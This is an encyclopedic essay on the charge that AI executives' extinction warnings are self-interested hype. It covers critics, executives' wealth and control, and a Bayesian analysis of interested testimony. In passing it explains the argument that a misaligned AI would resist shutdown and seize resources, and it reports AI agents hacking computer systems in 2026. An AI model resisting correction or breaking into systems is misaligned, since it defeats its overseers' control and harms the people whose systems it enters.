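# The charge that AI leaders are self-interested billionaires whose hype distracts from other social concerns

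## What the charge says and how it arose

Critics of the artificial intelligence (AI) industry often argue that its leaders are self-interested billionaires whose talk of a world-changing or world-ending technology is hype that distracts the public from more pressing problems. These leaders are the founders, chief executives and main owners of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose rocket company SpaceX owns the AI developer formerly called xAI. Hype means claims about a technology's power or importance that go beyond the evidence and attract money, attention or status.

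Lennard (2026) makes a typical statement of the charge in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, an opinion piece for The Intercept. Several AI leaders had just called for slower development, and Lennard asked why multibillionaires would agree that their own products might be too dangerous. She observed that the people who profit from AI are probably the same people who would profit from investment in AI safety. She called talk of human extinction "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms".

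That complaint bundles five claims:

1. AI leaders speak from self-interest. They say what brings them money, power or standing.
2. They exaggerate how powerful or important AI is.
3. Their warnings of danger work as advertising, because a machine that could kill everyone must be a very capable machine.
4. Their warnings are a bid for favourable rules. The usual name for success in such a bid is regulatory capture: regulated firms shape the rules so that the rules serve those firms and not the public.
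5. The talk distracts from other problems, which lose attention, money or action they would otherwise have had.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. The self-interest claim is about people's motives, the exaggeration claim is about what machines can do, and the distraction claim is about what newspapers cover, legislatures debate and budgets fund. Suppose a nurse believes that AI could wipe out humanity and that the executives who warn of it are honest, but also thinks that her city council spends its hearings on that danger and never gets round to the faulty software that sets her shifts. She accepts the distraction claim and rejects the other four.

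Real critics also combine these claims. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in Undark in 2023 that most signers of a public warning about extinction were "genuinely concerned", and that some were his friends and mentors. He suspected that market forces also played a part. His main argument was that the warning made good marketing, pointed towards easier rules and drew attention away from damage that AI was already doing, all of which could be true even if the signers were sincere. Lennard likewise sets aside the question of what the executives believe.

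### Existential risk, present harms and two research communities

Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently strips humanity of control over its future. The best-known argument for taking it seriously comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A superintelligence is a machine that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Bostrom argued that a system's ability does not determine its aims, so a very capable machine might pursue something its designers never intended. Almost any aim is easier for a machine to achieve if nobody can switch it off and it controls more resources. A capable machine with a slightly wrong aim would therefore have reason to resist correction and take what it needed, even if it bore people no malice. In *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile, Bostrom compares humanity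 before such a machine to "small children playing with a bomb".

Critics who say AI hype is a distraction usually mean that it distracts from present harms. These are the damage AI is already doing, such as biased decisions, surveillance, job loss, fraud and pollution from data centers. Sometimes critics mean problems that do not come from AI, such as poverty or climate change, which compete with it for attention and money.

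Two research communities have grown up around these worries: AI safety, which works mainly on loss of control and catastrophe, and AI ethics, which works mainly on present harms and injustice. Their dispute over priorities was well established before most of the public had heard of it. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a catalogue of objections by two writers who defend the view that the risk is real, has a section on the objection that other problems take priority. They answered that the problems don't have to compete for resources, since work on building safe machines would also help with many of the others. Calo's reply to this kind of argument was that people can attend to both in theory, but money and attention are finite in practice.

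### The first warnings and the first replies, 2014 to 2018

Bostrom's concern soon had famous backers. In October 2014 Musk told an audience at MIT that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. In January 2015 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wrote on Reddit that he was concerned about superintelligence and did not understand why some people were not. Hawking had no AI product to sell, and Musk did not co-found OpenAI until the end of 2015.

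Perhaps for that reason, the early critics said less about sales than about the kind of person who worries about superintelligence. In June 2016 Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher who studied the social effects of AI, published *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* in the New York Times. She called the hand-wringing over superintelligence a distraction from the sexism, racism and other discrimination that engineers were building into software that sorts people. The loudest voices in the debate, she wrote, were "affluent white men", for whom the biggest threat was perhaps "an artificially intelligent apex predator", while people who already faced bias had no need to imagine a threat. The Computer History Museum's *Panic and Privilege* contains a blunter version, in which men who had always been the smartest people around panicked at the thought of something smarter. This may well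 explain why one group found the idea gripping, but it doesn't settle whether the idea is true, since a fear can suit the temperament of the people who hold it and still be well founded.

In a talk in Zagreb in October 2016, published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the programmer Maciej Cegłowski criticised both the idea of superintelligence and the people who believe in it. He argued that nobody had a usable definition of intelligence, that complex minds would probably have complex motives, and that AI at the time improved by absorbing data and had no obvious means of rewriting itself. He also argued that people who believe trillions of future lives depend on AI will see work on malaria, war and global warming as a poor use of a clever person's time. He found this belief grandiose and close to a religion, and he thought it gave rich engineers an excuse to seek power. His favourite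 example was Altman, who then headed the start-up investor Y Combinator.

Unlike Lennard, Cegłowski thought that the industry's leaders were themselves distracted. In his account, they had built a powerful system of surveillance and social control but could not attend to it because they were preoccupied with "a crazy idea". He did not accuse them of deliberately fooling the public.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang went further and rejected the idea of a plot. Musk had told an interviewer about an AI that picks strawberries and, to pick more of them, turns the Earth's whole surface into strawberry fields. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, an essay for BuzzFeed, Chiang (2017) replied that such a machine behaves as technology start-ups hope to, growing without limit and destroying its competitors. He argued that the billionaires had based the danger they imagined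 on their own business model. Chiang thought their fears were probably genuine, but misplaced. He found it tempting to call the warnings "a deliberate ploy" to hide what Google and Facebook did with their users' data, but reasoned that Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook would then have been the loudest doomsayer, when in fact he was complacent about AI. Chiang worried instead about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon.

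Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, answered Chiang within weeks in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He pointed out that the worry came from Bostrom at Oxford and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, not from Silicon Valley, and that philosophers and scientists had endorsed it before any technology tycoon did. Many Hollywood celebrities speak out about global warming, he added, and Hollywood has a record of sexual harassment, yet nobody would conclude that harassment is the real problem and the warming a projection of it. This parallel seriously weakens Chiang's diagnosis, because a likeness between companies and imaginary machines is not evidence about actual machines. It doesn't address Chiang's worry about monopoly, however, and several of Alexander's own readers protested that capitalism had been Chiang's subject all along.

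### The two letters of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months some of the people warning about AI were also the people selling it.

The first of two open letters came in late March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks. It called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 1,000 people signed within days, among them Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that a few signatures were fake, including one in the name of Xi Jinping, and that Musk had left OpenAI on poor terms in 2018.

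Some of the sharpest replies came from researchers whose work the letter cited. In 2021, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published "Stochastic Parrots", a critique of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) wrote that the harms of AI "are real and present" and are caused by the people and corporations deploying it. They listed worker exploitation and data theft, a flood of synthetic text and images, and the concentration of power in few hands. They criticised the letter for emphasising longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important moral tasks, and asked regulators for transparency, accountability and protection against exploitative labour practices.

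Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, took a more divided view. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, a post on the blog he wrote with Sayash Kapoor, accepted misinformation, lost jobs and safety as risks but disputed how the letter described each. In remarks collected in Techdirt's *It’s Good That AI Tech Bros Are Thinking*, he called the letter's questions about nonhuman minds replacing humanity "nonsense". He also called the same worries "valid long-term concerns" that people had "repeatedly strategically deployed to divert attention from present harms". The word "strategically" implies intent, which Cegłowski and Chiang had not alleged. Narayanan also feared that alarm would lead companies to deny outside researchers access to their models. Techdirt's article added that frightened lawmakers might write rules that favour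 a few supposedly trustworthy giants and leave AI to them, much as the outcry over Facebook's privacy failures had led to calls for Facebook to control more data.

The second letter, published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, was a single sentence. Its signers said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the company heads Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed, along with Bengio, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and hundreds of others.

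Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, gave the answer that later critics have repeated most. In Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*, she called the statement "a media stunt" that made the signers' technology look far more powerful than it was and drew attention away from harms people were already suffering. A week earlier, Altman had said that OpenAI might leave the European Union over its planned AI law, and Bender was not surprised that companies in that position wanted to change the subject. Her account fits Altman much better than it fits Bengio, a professor in Montreal with no chatbot to promote. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist and fellow at Mozilla, raised an objection that did not depend on the signers' motives when she asked why something should have to threaten extinction to matter.

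Other critics focused on who holds power. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on the day of the statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that the greatest risks of a technology come from the people who control it. An editorial reposted by the AI Now Institute added that talk of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to compete for it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation, and that letters from industry leaders determine who counts as an expert. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna then gave the fullest list of present harms in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, from wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography to wage theft by management software. They also relied more than most critics on the claim that AI's abilities are exaggerated. They compared chatbots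 to enormous Magic 8 Balls that cannot understand or reason, and therefore considered the extinction scenario a fantasy.

### September 2026

By the end of 2025 the charge had become common in magazine essays. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes technology "prophets" who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as humanity's only protection from it. Opponents of regulation were making their own version of the charge. In a long post on X in August 2026, Amodei defended Anthropic's approach to regulation and to talking about risk. David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official, retorted that Amodei wanted a DMV for AI, referring to the American offices that license drivers (Fortune, 2026).

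On 2 September Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic had stopped part of its training work after AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked into computer systems. The following week the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. Musk endorsed it an hour later, Altman at 12:30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m. Late that night Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". By the next morning, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*,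 President Trump had blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns.

The industry was split. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reported that Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown and that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, saw no need for new laws. Chiang's 2017 observation therefore still held nine years later. One of the richest men in the business, with as much to hide as any of the others, was not sounding the alarm.

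Several critical articles followed, including Lennard's on 14 September. Two days later, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour applied the term criti-hype, which the scholar Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that accepts a technology's exaggerated claims and so helps spread them. Seymour accepted that Coxon and other insiders were sincere, but thought that they mistook regularities in a program's output for goals of its own and that this mistake served the industry. Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, complained that elites obsess over the end of the world while most people have bigger problems. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic linked exaggeration to present harms, arguing that inflated ideas of what AI can do had encouraged its use in war and health care before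 it was ready. Serazio (2026) brought the advertising claim to the business press in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Alexander (2026) replied in October with *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, which sorted the motives that critics allege into hype, distraction and regulatory capture, and called all these stories "clearly false".

The critics agree about the executives but about little else. Sacks wants fewer rules for AI companies, while Gebru, Bender and their colleagues want more, aimed at systems already in use. They would welcome a law that forced companies to disclose their training data, and he would presumably oppose it. The socialist writers object most to who owns the technology and how much of society's wealth it takes, and their natural allies are the residents fighting new data centers.

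The socialist left is also divided. In *Marxism in the Age of AI*, an essay for the socialist magazine Cosmonaut, Villarreal (2026) agrees that there is an AI bubble and that nobody should take the companies' claims at face value. But he argues that left-wing scepticism has warped his fellow socialists' judgement, and that AI able to match people in all areas is coming, with all the risks the executives describe.

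## What AI leaders stand to gain, and whether that discredits what they say

The complaint about self-interest is that AI leaders gain when people believe them, and that this gain is a reason to disbelieve them. Anyone can use company filings to check much of the first claim, but not to settle the second.

Testimony is interested when the speaker gains from being believed. The gain may be money, power over the technology, or status, meaning a reputation as the person who decides the course of history. A leader can have plenty of one and little of another. Altman, for example, runs one of the most valuable private companies in the world but owns almost none of it.

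### Money

Most AI leaders are very rich, though some are hundreds of times richer than others. The table gives Forbes estimates for everyone except Amodei. InternetUA's *Ілон Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026) reported the December estimates, and Huxiu's *OpenAI总裁Greg Brockman身家255亿美元首次进入福布斯美国富豪榜前50* (2026) reported those for September. Amodei's figure comes from Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (2026), which valued his shares at their price on 20 November.

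| Leader | Main company | Estimated wealth | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | SpaceX, Tesla | $890 billion | 1 December |
| Larry Page | Google | $244 billion | 1 December |
| Sergey Brin | Google | $225 billion | 1 December |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta, the owner of Facebook | $218 billion | 1 December |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | $133 billion | 1 December |
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI | $25.5 billion | September |
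| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | about $20 billion | 20 November |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | $3.3 billion | September |

Nearly all of this wealth is in shares, so it moves with the stock market. Musk became the first trillionaire in June with SpaceX's IPO, its first sale of shares to the general public, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk becomes the world's first trillionaire with SpaceX's IPO*. He then dropped below a trillion dollars and climbed back on 5 October, when his fortune grew by $65 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Musk is a trillionaire again as SpaceX claws back post-IPO slump* (2026). Amodei's holding is worth less than a third of that day's gain. But much of Musk's money comes from rockets and cars, while Amodei's depends almost entirely on AI.

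Anthropic is the awkward case for anyone defending the leaders' motives, because Amodei called for slower development on 12 September and took the company public on 19 November. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports that the company sold shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, beating the record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June. By the end of the first day, the market valued Anthropic at $1.27 trillion. Its seven founders hold almost equal stakes, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, puts at about 1.4% each. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, each founder sold about $280 million of shares in the offering. That was less than 2% of what each of them held, and the value of the rest still depends on what investors think of Anthropic.

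Amazon and Google together own stakes in Anthropic worth about $316 billion, more than twice what its seven founders hold. Anthropic's employees had options and shares worth nearly $250 billion at the offering price, and Cameron cites an estimate that almost all of its roughly 5,300 workers became millionaires. So many people besides the executives have a financial interest in Anthropic's success, including the researchers outsiders might otherwise rely on to check what the executives say.

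Just as much money is at stake at OpenAI, but it is distributed differently. Investors valued the company at $852 billion in March, and by September they were discussing a valuation of $1.2 trillion. Brockman, its president, owns a little under 3%. Altman has no direct stake, only what he calls a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by Y Combinator. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) describes an interview in which he called his refusal of stock a mistake and a "big trust-destroying thing". Apparently, people find the motives of a chief executive with no shares harder to understand than those of one who simply wants to get rich.

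Evidence of what someone wanted, as opposed to what he received, is rare, but Brockman's diary provides some. In August 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit and its founders were arguing over whether to add a business, he asked himself in the diary what would get him to a billion dollars. Huxiu recounts how Musk used the line in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which a jury rejected because Musk had sued too late. Brockman testified that he had wanted the effort he put into OpenAI to be worth something. The entry is good evidence that he wanted to be rich, but not that he said anything about AI that he didn't believe.

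#### Promises to give it away

Several of these people have publicly promised to give away at least half of their wealth. Musk and Zuckerberg did so by signing the Giving Pledge more than a decade ago, and Altman signed it in 2024. Anthropic's founders promised 80% of their wealth in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported their promise alongside Amodei's warning about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which contains the warning, adds that Anthropic's staff have individually pledged shares too, and criticises rich people in technology for dismissing philanthropy as fraudulent or useless.

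Most of these promises have not yet been fulfilled. Anthropic's filing describes the founders' pledge as voluntary and not legally binding. Lichtenberg found that 4.6 million of the shares listed under Amodei's name, just under 2%, are already in donor-advised funds, which hold money irrevocably given to charity. Anthropic itself has put about 847 million shares, or 5% of the total, into a public benefit fund. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held interests in the company worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is about 25 cents for every $1,000 it held. The foundation could hardly have spent most of that wealth without selling shares in a private company, but the gap is still enormous.

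If the Anthropic founders keep their pledge to donate, each would still have about $4 billion at November's prices, which is more than Altman has now, and together they would decide where roughly $114 billion went. The pledge weakens the suspicion that they want money for personal luxuries. It does less to weaken the suspicion that they want the share price to rise, because choosing who receives that much money is a form of power, and donors with favourite causes also prefer to have more to give.

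### Power over the technology

A person can control a company without owning most of it, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes* (Gioino, 2026) explains that most of his shares carry ten votes each, while an ordinary share carries one. In the summer of 2026, with Californians due to vote on a one-off 5% tax on billionaires' wealth, Zuckerberg told Meta's directors that he would have to start moving out of the state. To pay the tax, he would have had to sell shares, which lose their extra votes when he sells them. The directors didn't think he was close to losing control, but they agreed to issue a new kind of share with no votes, which he can sell without giving up his majority of the votes.

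This bargaining is better evidence of Zuckerberg's motives than any estimate of his wealth, because money and control were in conflict here. He could have paid the tax bill by selling ordinary shares, but he held out for an arrangement that would protect his votes and also cover similar taxes elsewhere in future.

Anthropic's founders own about a tenth of the company and hold 50.1% of the votes. Amodei wrote in the same essay that those at the front of the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power". The founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth but have kept majority control. They could reasonably argue that this protects safety because outside shareholders would push for faster growth and less caution, but founders who simply enjoyed being in charge would also have kept their votes.

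Left-wing critics usually mean more by power than shareholder votes. Hart-Landsberg (2026), in *Tech billionaires, the AI threat and resistance*, argues that visions of superintelligence and space colonies disguise a political programme. He credits technology billionaires with winning corporate tax cuts, subsidies for chip makers and data centers, and more fossil fuel production. The gains he lists are large, but his account is weaker where it treats the billionaires as one bloc. He places Amodei and Sacks in the same community, but they spent the autumn of 2026 in open conflict over whether the government should regulate AI companies at all.

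### Being the person on whom history turns

Some critics think money explains too little of what motivates AI leaders. Altman told an interviewer that he used to be very motivated by money but there was no more "stuff" he wanted. Asked whether he did the job for power, he said this "would be closer to true". He also said he wanted to have the most interesting and impactful job in the world and to leave a mark.

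O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, centers his essay on this kind of motive. He argues that leaders who warn of catastrophe while building AI become "humanity's reluctant guardians, burdened with terrible knowledge and awesome responsibility", and that governments must then depend on them for safety. In his view, this role also requires vast investment, light regulation and decisions made by a few people, and he does not think that is an accident.

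Two 2025 books develop the idea. Adam Becker, a science journalist who trained as an astrophysicist, argues in *More Everything Forever* that beliefs about superintelligence, immortality and space settlement give billionaires a moral licence. If the whole future depends on technology, building a bigger technology company becomes a duty, and ordinary objections to it look petty. He says the beliefs also offer hope of escaping death. In *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao, a journalist who has covered OpenAI since its early years, compares AI companies to colonial empires. Empires justified taking land and labour by claiming that they were bringing civilisation and that a worse empire would take over if they stopped. In her account, the people at OpenAI who expected AI to bring paradise and those who feared it would bring disaster both concluded that they should be the ones to build it.

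Hao's comparison identifies a real pattern, in which people decide that AI is too dangerous for those who control it but safe enough to develop themselves. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI partly because they did not trust Google to control advanced AI. Amodei and his colleagues then left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and Musk later founded xAI as another rival.

But the pattern doesn't establish the motive, because a sincere and frightened person might do the same. The status argument also fits almost any behaviour. On this argument, a leader gains status as a prophet if he warns of doom, as a saviour if he promises abundance, and as a martyr if he resigns in protest. Because the argument would fit any of these choices, the one he makes doesn't support it.

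Better evidence would come from choices that a frightened leader and a vain one would make differently. Suppose a government offered to slow all the leading companies equally and to hand the most dangerous research to a public laboratory, with none of the present leaders in charge. A leader who mainly feared extinction should welcome that, while one who mainly wanted to be the guardian would find reasons to object and keep preferring plans centred on his own company. Private emails from September 2017, which came out in Musk's lawsuit, also offer some evidence. In them, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk that the negotiations had shown how important absolute control was to Musk, and told Altman that he didn't understand why Altman cared so much about the title of chief executive. Sutskever was writing to colleagues and risked a quarrel, so his emails deserve more weight than an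 essayist's reading of the leaders' characters, although they show a wish for control more clearly than a wish for glory.

### Why a bad motive does not make a claim false

Even if the leaders want money, control and a place in history, it would not follow that AI is safe. A roofer who tells you that your roof leaks wants to sell you a new one, but that motive doesn't affect whether the roof leaks.

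Logicians call rejecting a claim because of the speaker's circumstances, such as a financial stake, a circumstantial ad hominem. The related genetic fallacy is judging a belief true or false by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he hit on the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. The dream was poor evidence for the structure, but benzene is a ring. Chiang's comparison between start-ups and runaway machines commits the genetic fallacy only if he meant it to show that the machines pose no danger.

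Amodei's shares in his company matter a great deal when he makes claims that outsiders can't check, such as what an unreleased model did in the company's laboratory, because listeners then have to rely on his honesty and judgement. His shares are irrelevant when he gives an argument whose steps anyone can follow, or publishes an experiment that others can repeat, because nobody has to take his word for it.

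Courts have also had to decide how far to trust people with a stake in what they say. Until 1843, English courts barred witnesses who had a financial stake in a case. Parliament then let them testify and left juries to decide how far to believe them. American courts normally exclude second-hand reports but make an exception for a statement against interest, which harms the speaker's own interests and is therefore harder to explain by self-interest. Both practices treat interest as a matter of degree, and basic probability theory can show how much less to believe a speaker who has a stake.

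### How much to discount a warning

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that AI poses a grave danger, and then an expert who gains nothing either way warns that it does. The expert would have an 80% chance of giving this warning if the danger were real and a 20% chance if it were not.

In 1,000 possible worlds like this one, the danger would be real in 300, and the expert would warn of it in 240 of those. In the other 700, there would be no real danger, but the expert would still warn of it in 140. The danger would therefore be real in 240 of the 380 worlds with a warning, so hearing the warning should raise the listener's belief that the danger is real from 30% to about 63%. This calculation uses Bayes's rule, the standard method for updating a belief on new evidence.

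An executive who profits from warning of the danger would, too, warn with probability 0.8 if it were real, but because he profits, he would also warn with probability 0.7 if it were not. He warns in 240 of the 300 dangerous worlds and 490 of the 700 safe ones. The danger is real in 240 of those 730 cases, or about 33%, so his warning raises the listener's estimate only slightly from the original 30%.

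Finally, suppose an employee must give up valuable shares to issue a warning. Some people would stay quiet to keep their shares even when the danger is real, so the chance of a warning in that case falls to 0.6. But very few would give up their shares when there is no danger, so the chance of a false alarm falls to 0.05. That gives 180 true warnings and 35 false ones, and belief in the danger rises to about 84%.

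| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expert | 0.8 | 0.2 | 63% | 10% |
| Executive who profits from warning | 0.8 | 0.7 | 33% | 22% |
| Speaker who pays for warning | 0.6 | 0.05 | 84% | 15% |

The executive's warning is nearly worthless as evidence, but it gives the listener no reason to lower his belief below 30%. It would be a mistake to conclude from the executive's profits that AI must be safe. The listener should return to roughly what he believed before the warning and look for better evidence.

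An executive's warning is evidence of safety only if he is more likely to warn of a false danger than of a true one. That is conceivable, since tobacco companies denied for decades a danger they knew was real. If an executive would warn with probability 0.4 when the danger was real and 0.7 when it was not, his warning would lower a 30% belief in the danger to about 20%. Some critics seem to have this in mind when they argue that companies advertise the risk of extinction and hide the harm they are already doing. But these are different dangers, and hiding one is no evidence that the other is imaginary. For the argument to work, critics would need to show that companies hide signs of the catastrophe they warn about.

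The executive's case depends most on the 0.7 chance that he would warn of a danger that wasn't there, and nobody has measured that chance. If it were 0.4, his warning would raise belief to 46%. One reason to choose a lower number is that Zuckerberg and Huang, who also have fortunes in AI, have not joined the warnings. Another is that public alarm about AI can cost a leader money, as the sell-off after the American midterm elections in November 2026 shows. Democrats won sweeping victories, investors feared tighter rules on data centers, and AI shares fell. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang drops from world’s top 10 richest after Nvidia chips sell-off* (2026) reports that Musk, who had endorsed slower development less than two months earlier, lost billions along with Huang. Rules on data centers are not the same as a slowdown in training, however.

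Counting signatures can also mislead. Warnings from ten executives who had each made up their minds separately would together persuade a listener about as much as a warning from one independent expert. But when Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's September essay on the day it appeared, they had all read the same text and the same news and may have watched one another, so their endorsements were much weaker evidence than three separate judgements.

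It is also hard to tell whether a speaker has given anything up for what he says. In September Altman ruled out an OpenAI IPO in 2026. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that he called it an "ill-advised moment" because of what safety would require, and *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) notes that he did not blame the markets. Turning down one of the largest share sales in history was a smaller sacrifice than it seems, because private investors were already discussing a $1.2 trillion valuation, the company could still list a year later, and Altman owned almost no shares to sell. His decision is only slightly better evidence of sincerity than a speech would be.

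### Reassurance and criticism from interested people

The same discount applies to people who say that AI is safe. In September Huang saw no need for new laws. He lost $15.1 billion on the day of the November sell-off, when Nvidia's shares fell by 9.3%, so he has about as strong a reason as anyone to hope that legislators agree with him. Suppose an executive like him would offer reassurance with probability 0.8 if the danger were not real and 0.7 if it were. His reassurance would then lower a listener's belief that the danger is real from 30% to about 27%. With these numbers, also hearing the executive who profits from warning would return that belief to exactly 30%.

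In August 2026, Zuckerberg warned against concentrating the power of AI among a few and presented Meta as the company that would spread it to individuals (Mion, 2026, *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*). He has an obvious interest in saying so, since he holds 61% of the votes in Meta. But Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, who had no social network to promote, had raised a similar worry in 2023. Zuckerberg's interest is a strong reason to doubt his promise that Meta will spread the power, but no reason to doubt the argument that concentrated power is dangerous, which a reader can judge without trusting him.

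Critics of the AI leaders have interests too. Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, and Hart-Landsberg notes that Craft Ventures, the investment fund Sacks co-founded, has put money into SpaceX and xAI, which compete with Anthropic. Becker and Hao sell books, as do Bender and Hanna (*The AI Con*, 2025) and Narayanan and Kapoor, who used the title *AI Snake Oil* for a newsletter and then a book. The sums are tiny next to $20 billion, though they may matter as much to a writer as a far larger sum does to a billionaire. Keeping an audience is probably a stronger incentive than the money. Writers whose readers came to hear that AI is a fraud will lose some of them by saying that it works, as will writers who tell readers afraid of extinction that they can relax.

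Critics deserve attention when they say something unwelcome to their own side, as Villarreal did when he criticised the left's scepticism in a socialist magazine. He gains little from Anthropic's share price and may have annoyed his friends. His article is therefore hard to dismiss as self-interest, though it still has to be judged on its arguments.

The most useful witnesses are those with no stake, and they may become rarer as AI fortunes grow. Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and also led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. If the Anthropic founders now spend much of their $114 billion on AI safety research, many researchers who might have served as independent experts will be paid with money from Anthropic shares.

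## Whether AI leaders believe their own warnings

A warning is sincere if the person who gives it believes it about as strongly as he says he does. An executive is insincere if he privately puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and tells a legislature that it is grave, or if he privately puts it at 25% and tells investors that all will be well. A sincere warning is stronger evidence, because an executive who says only what he believes will raise fewer false alarms than one who says whatever brings in money.

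Even if AI leaders believe their warnings, AI may be safe and the leaders may be behaving badly. Sincere people can be wrong, and they can also have something to gain or fail to act on what they say. A surgeon who smokes, for example, may honestly tell a patient that smoking kills and that he needs an operation she will be paid for. But critics who call the warnings a stunt or a ploy are accusing the leaders of dishonesty, and they would be mistaken if the leaders believe what they say.

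Alexander's October essay is devoted to defending the leaders on this point. He argues that experts who don't work for the big AI companies are just as worried as those who do, that the leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies to promote, and that a plot to enrich AI companies by calling their product deadly would be "incredibly dumb". He considers the question settled, unlike most debates about AI. His sources mostly support him, but they are less clear-cut than his summary of them.

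### Researchers with no company to promote

Alexander's main evidence for the first step is a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2024. Its 1,580 respondents had presented papers at big AI conferences, and by his account most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently powerless. About 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

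Grace has run nearly the same survey four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote, the team contacted about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could reach who had published in six leading venues, and offered to pay them. About 15% took part. The team asked randomly chosen groups differently worded questions about the chance of extinction, and the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording.

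People who are frightened of AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it, so the people who replied may differ from those who did not. This kind of self-selection can make a large difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event at Harvard whose audience answered a question adapted from Grace's. Their average answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among researchers in 2023.

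Grace argues in her defence that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so few people could have joined in order to sound an alarm. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so committed campaigners are unlikely to have produced the result. But many of the answers are therefore quick guesses by people who know a lot about AI and have hardly thought about extinction. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam who took part and later regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions never specified how AI would kill anyone.

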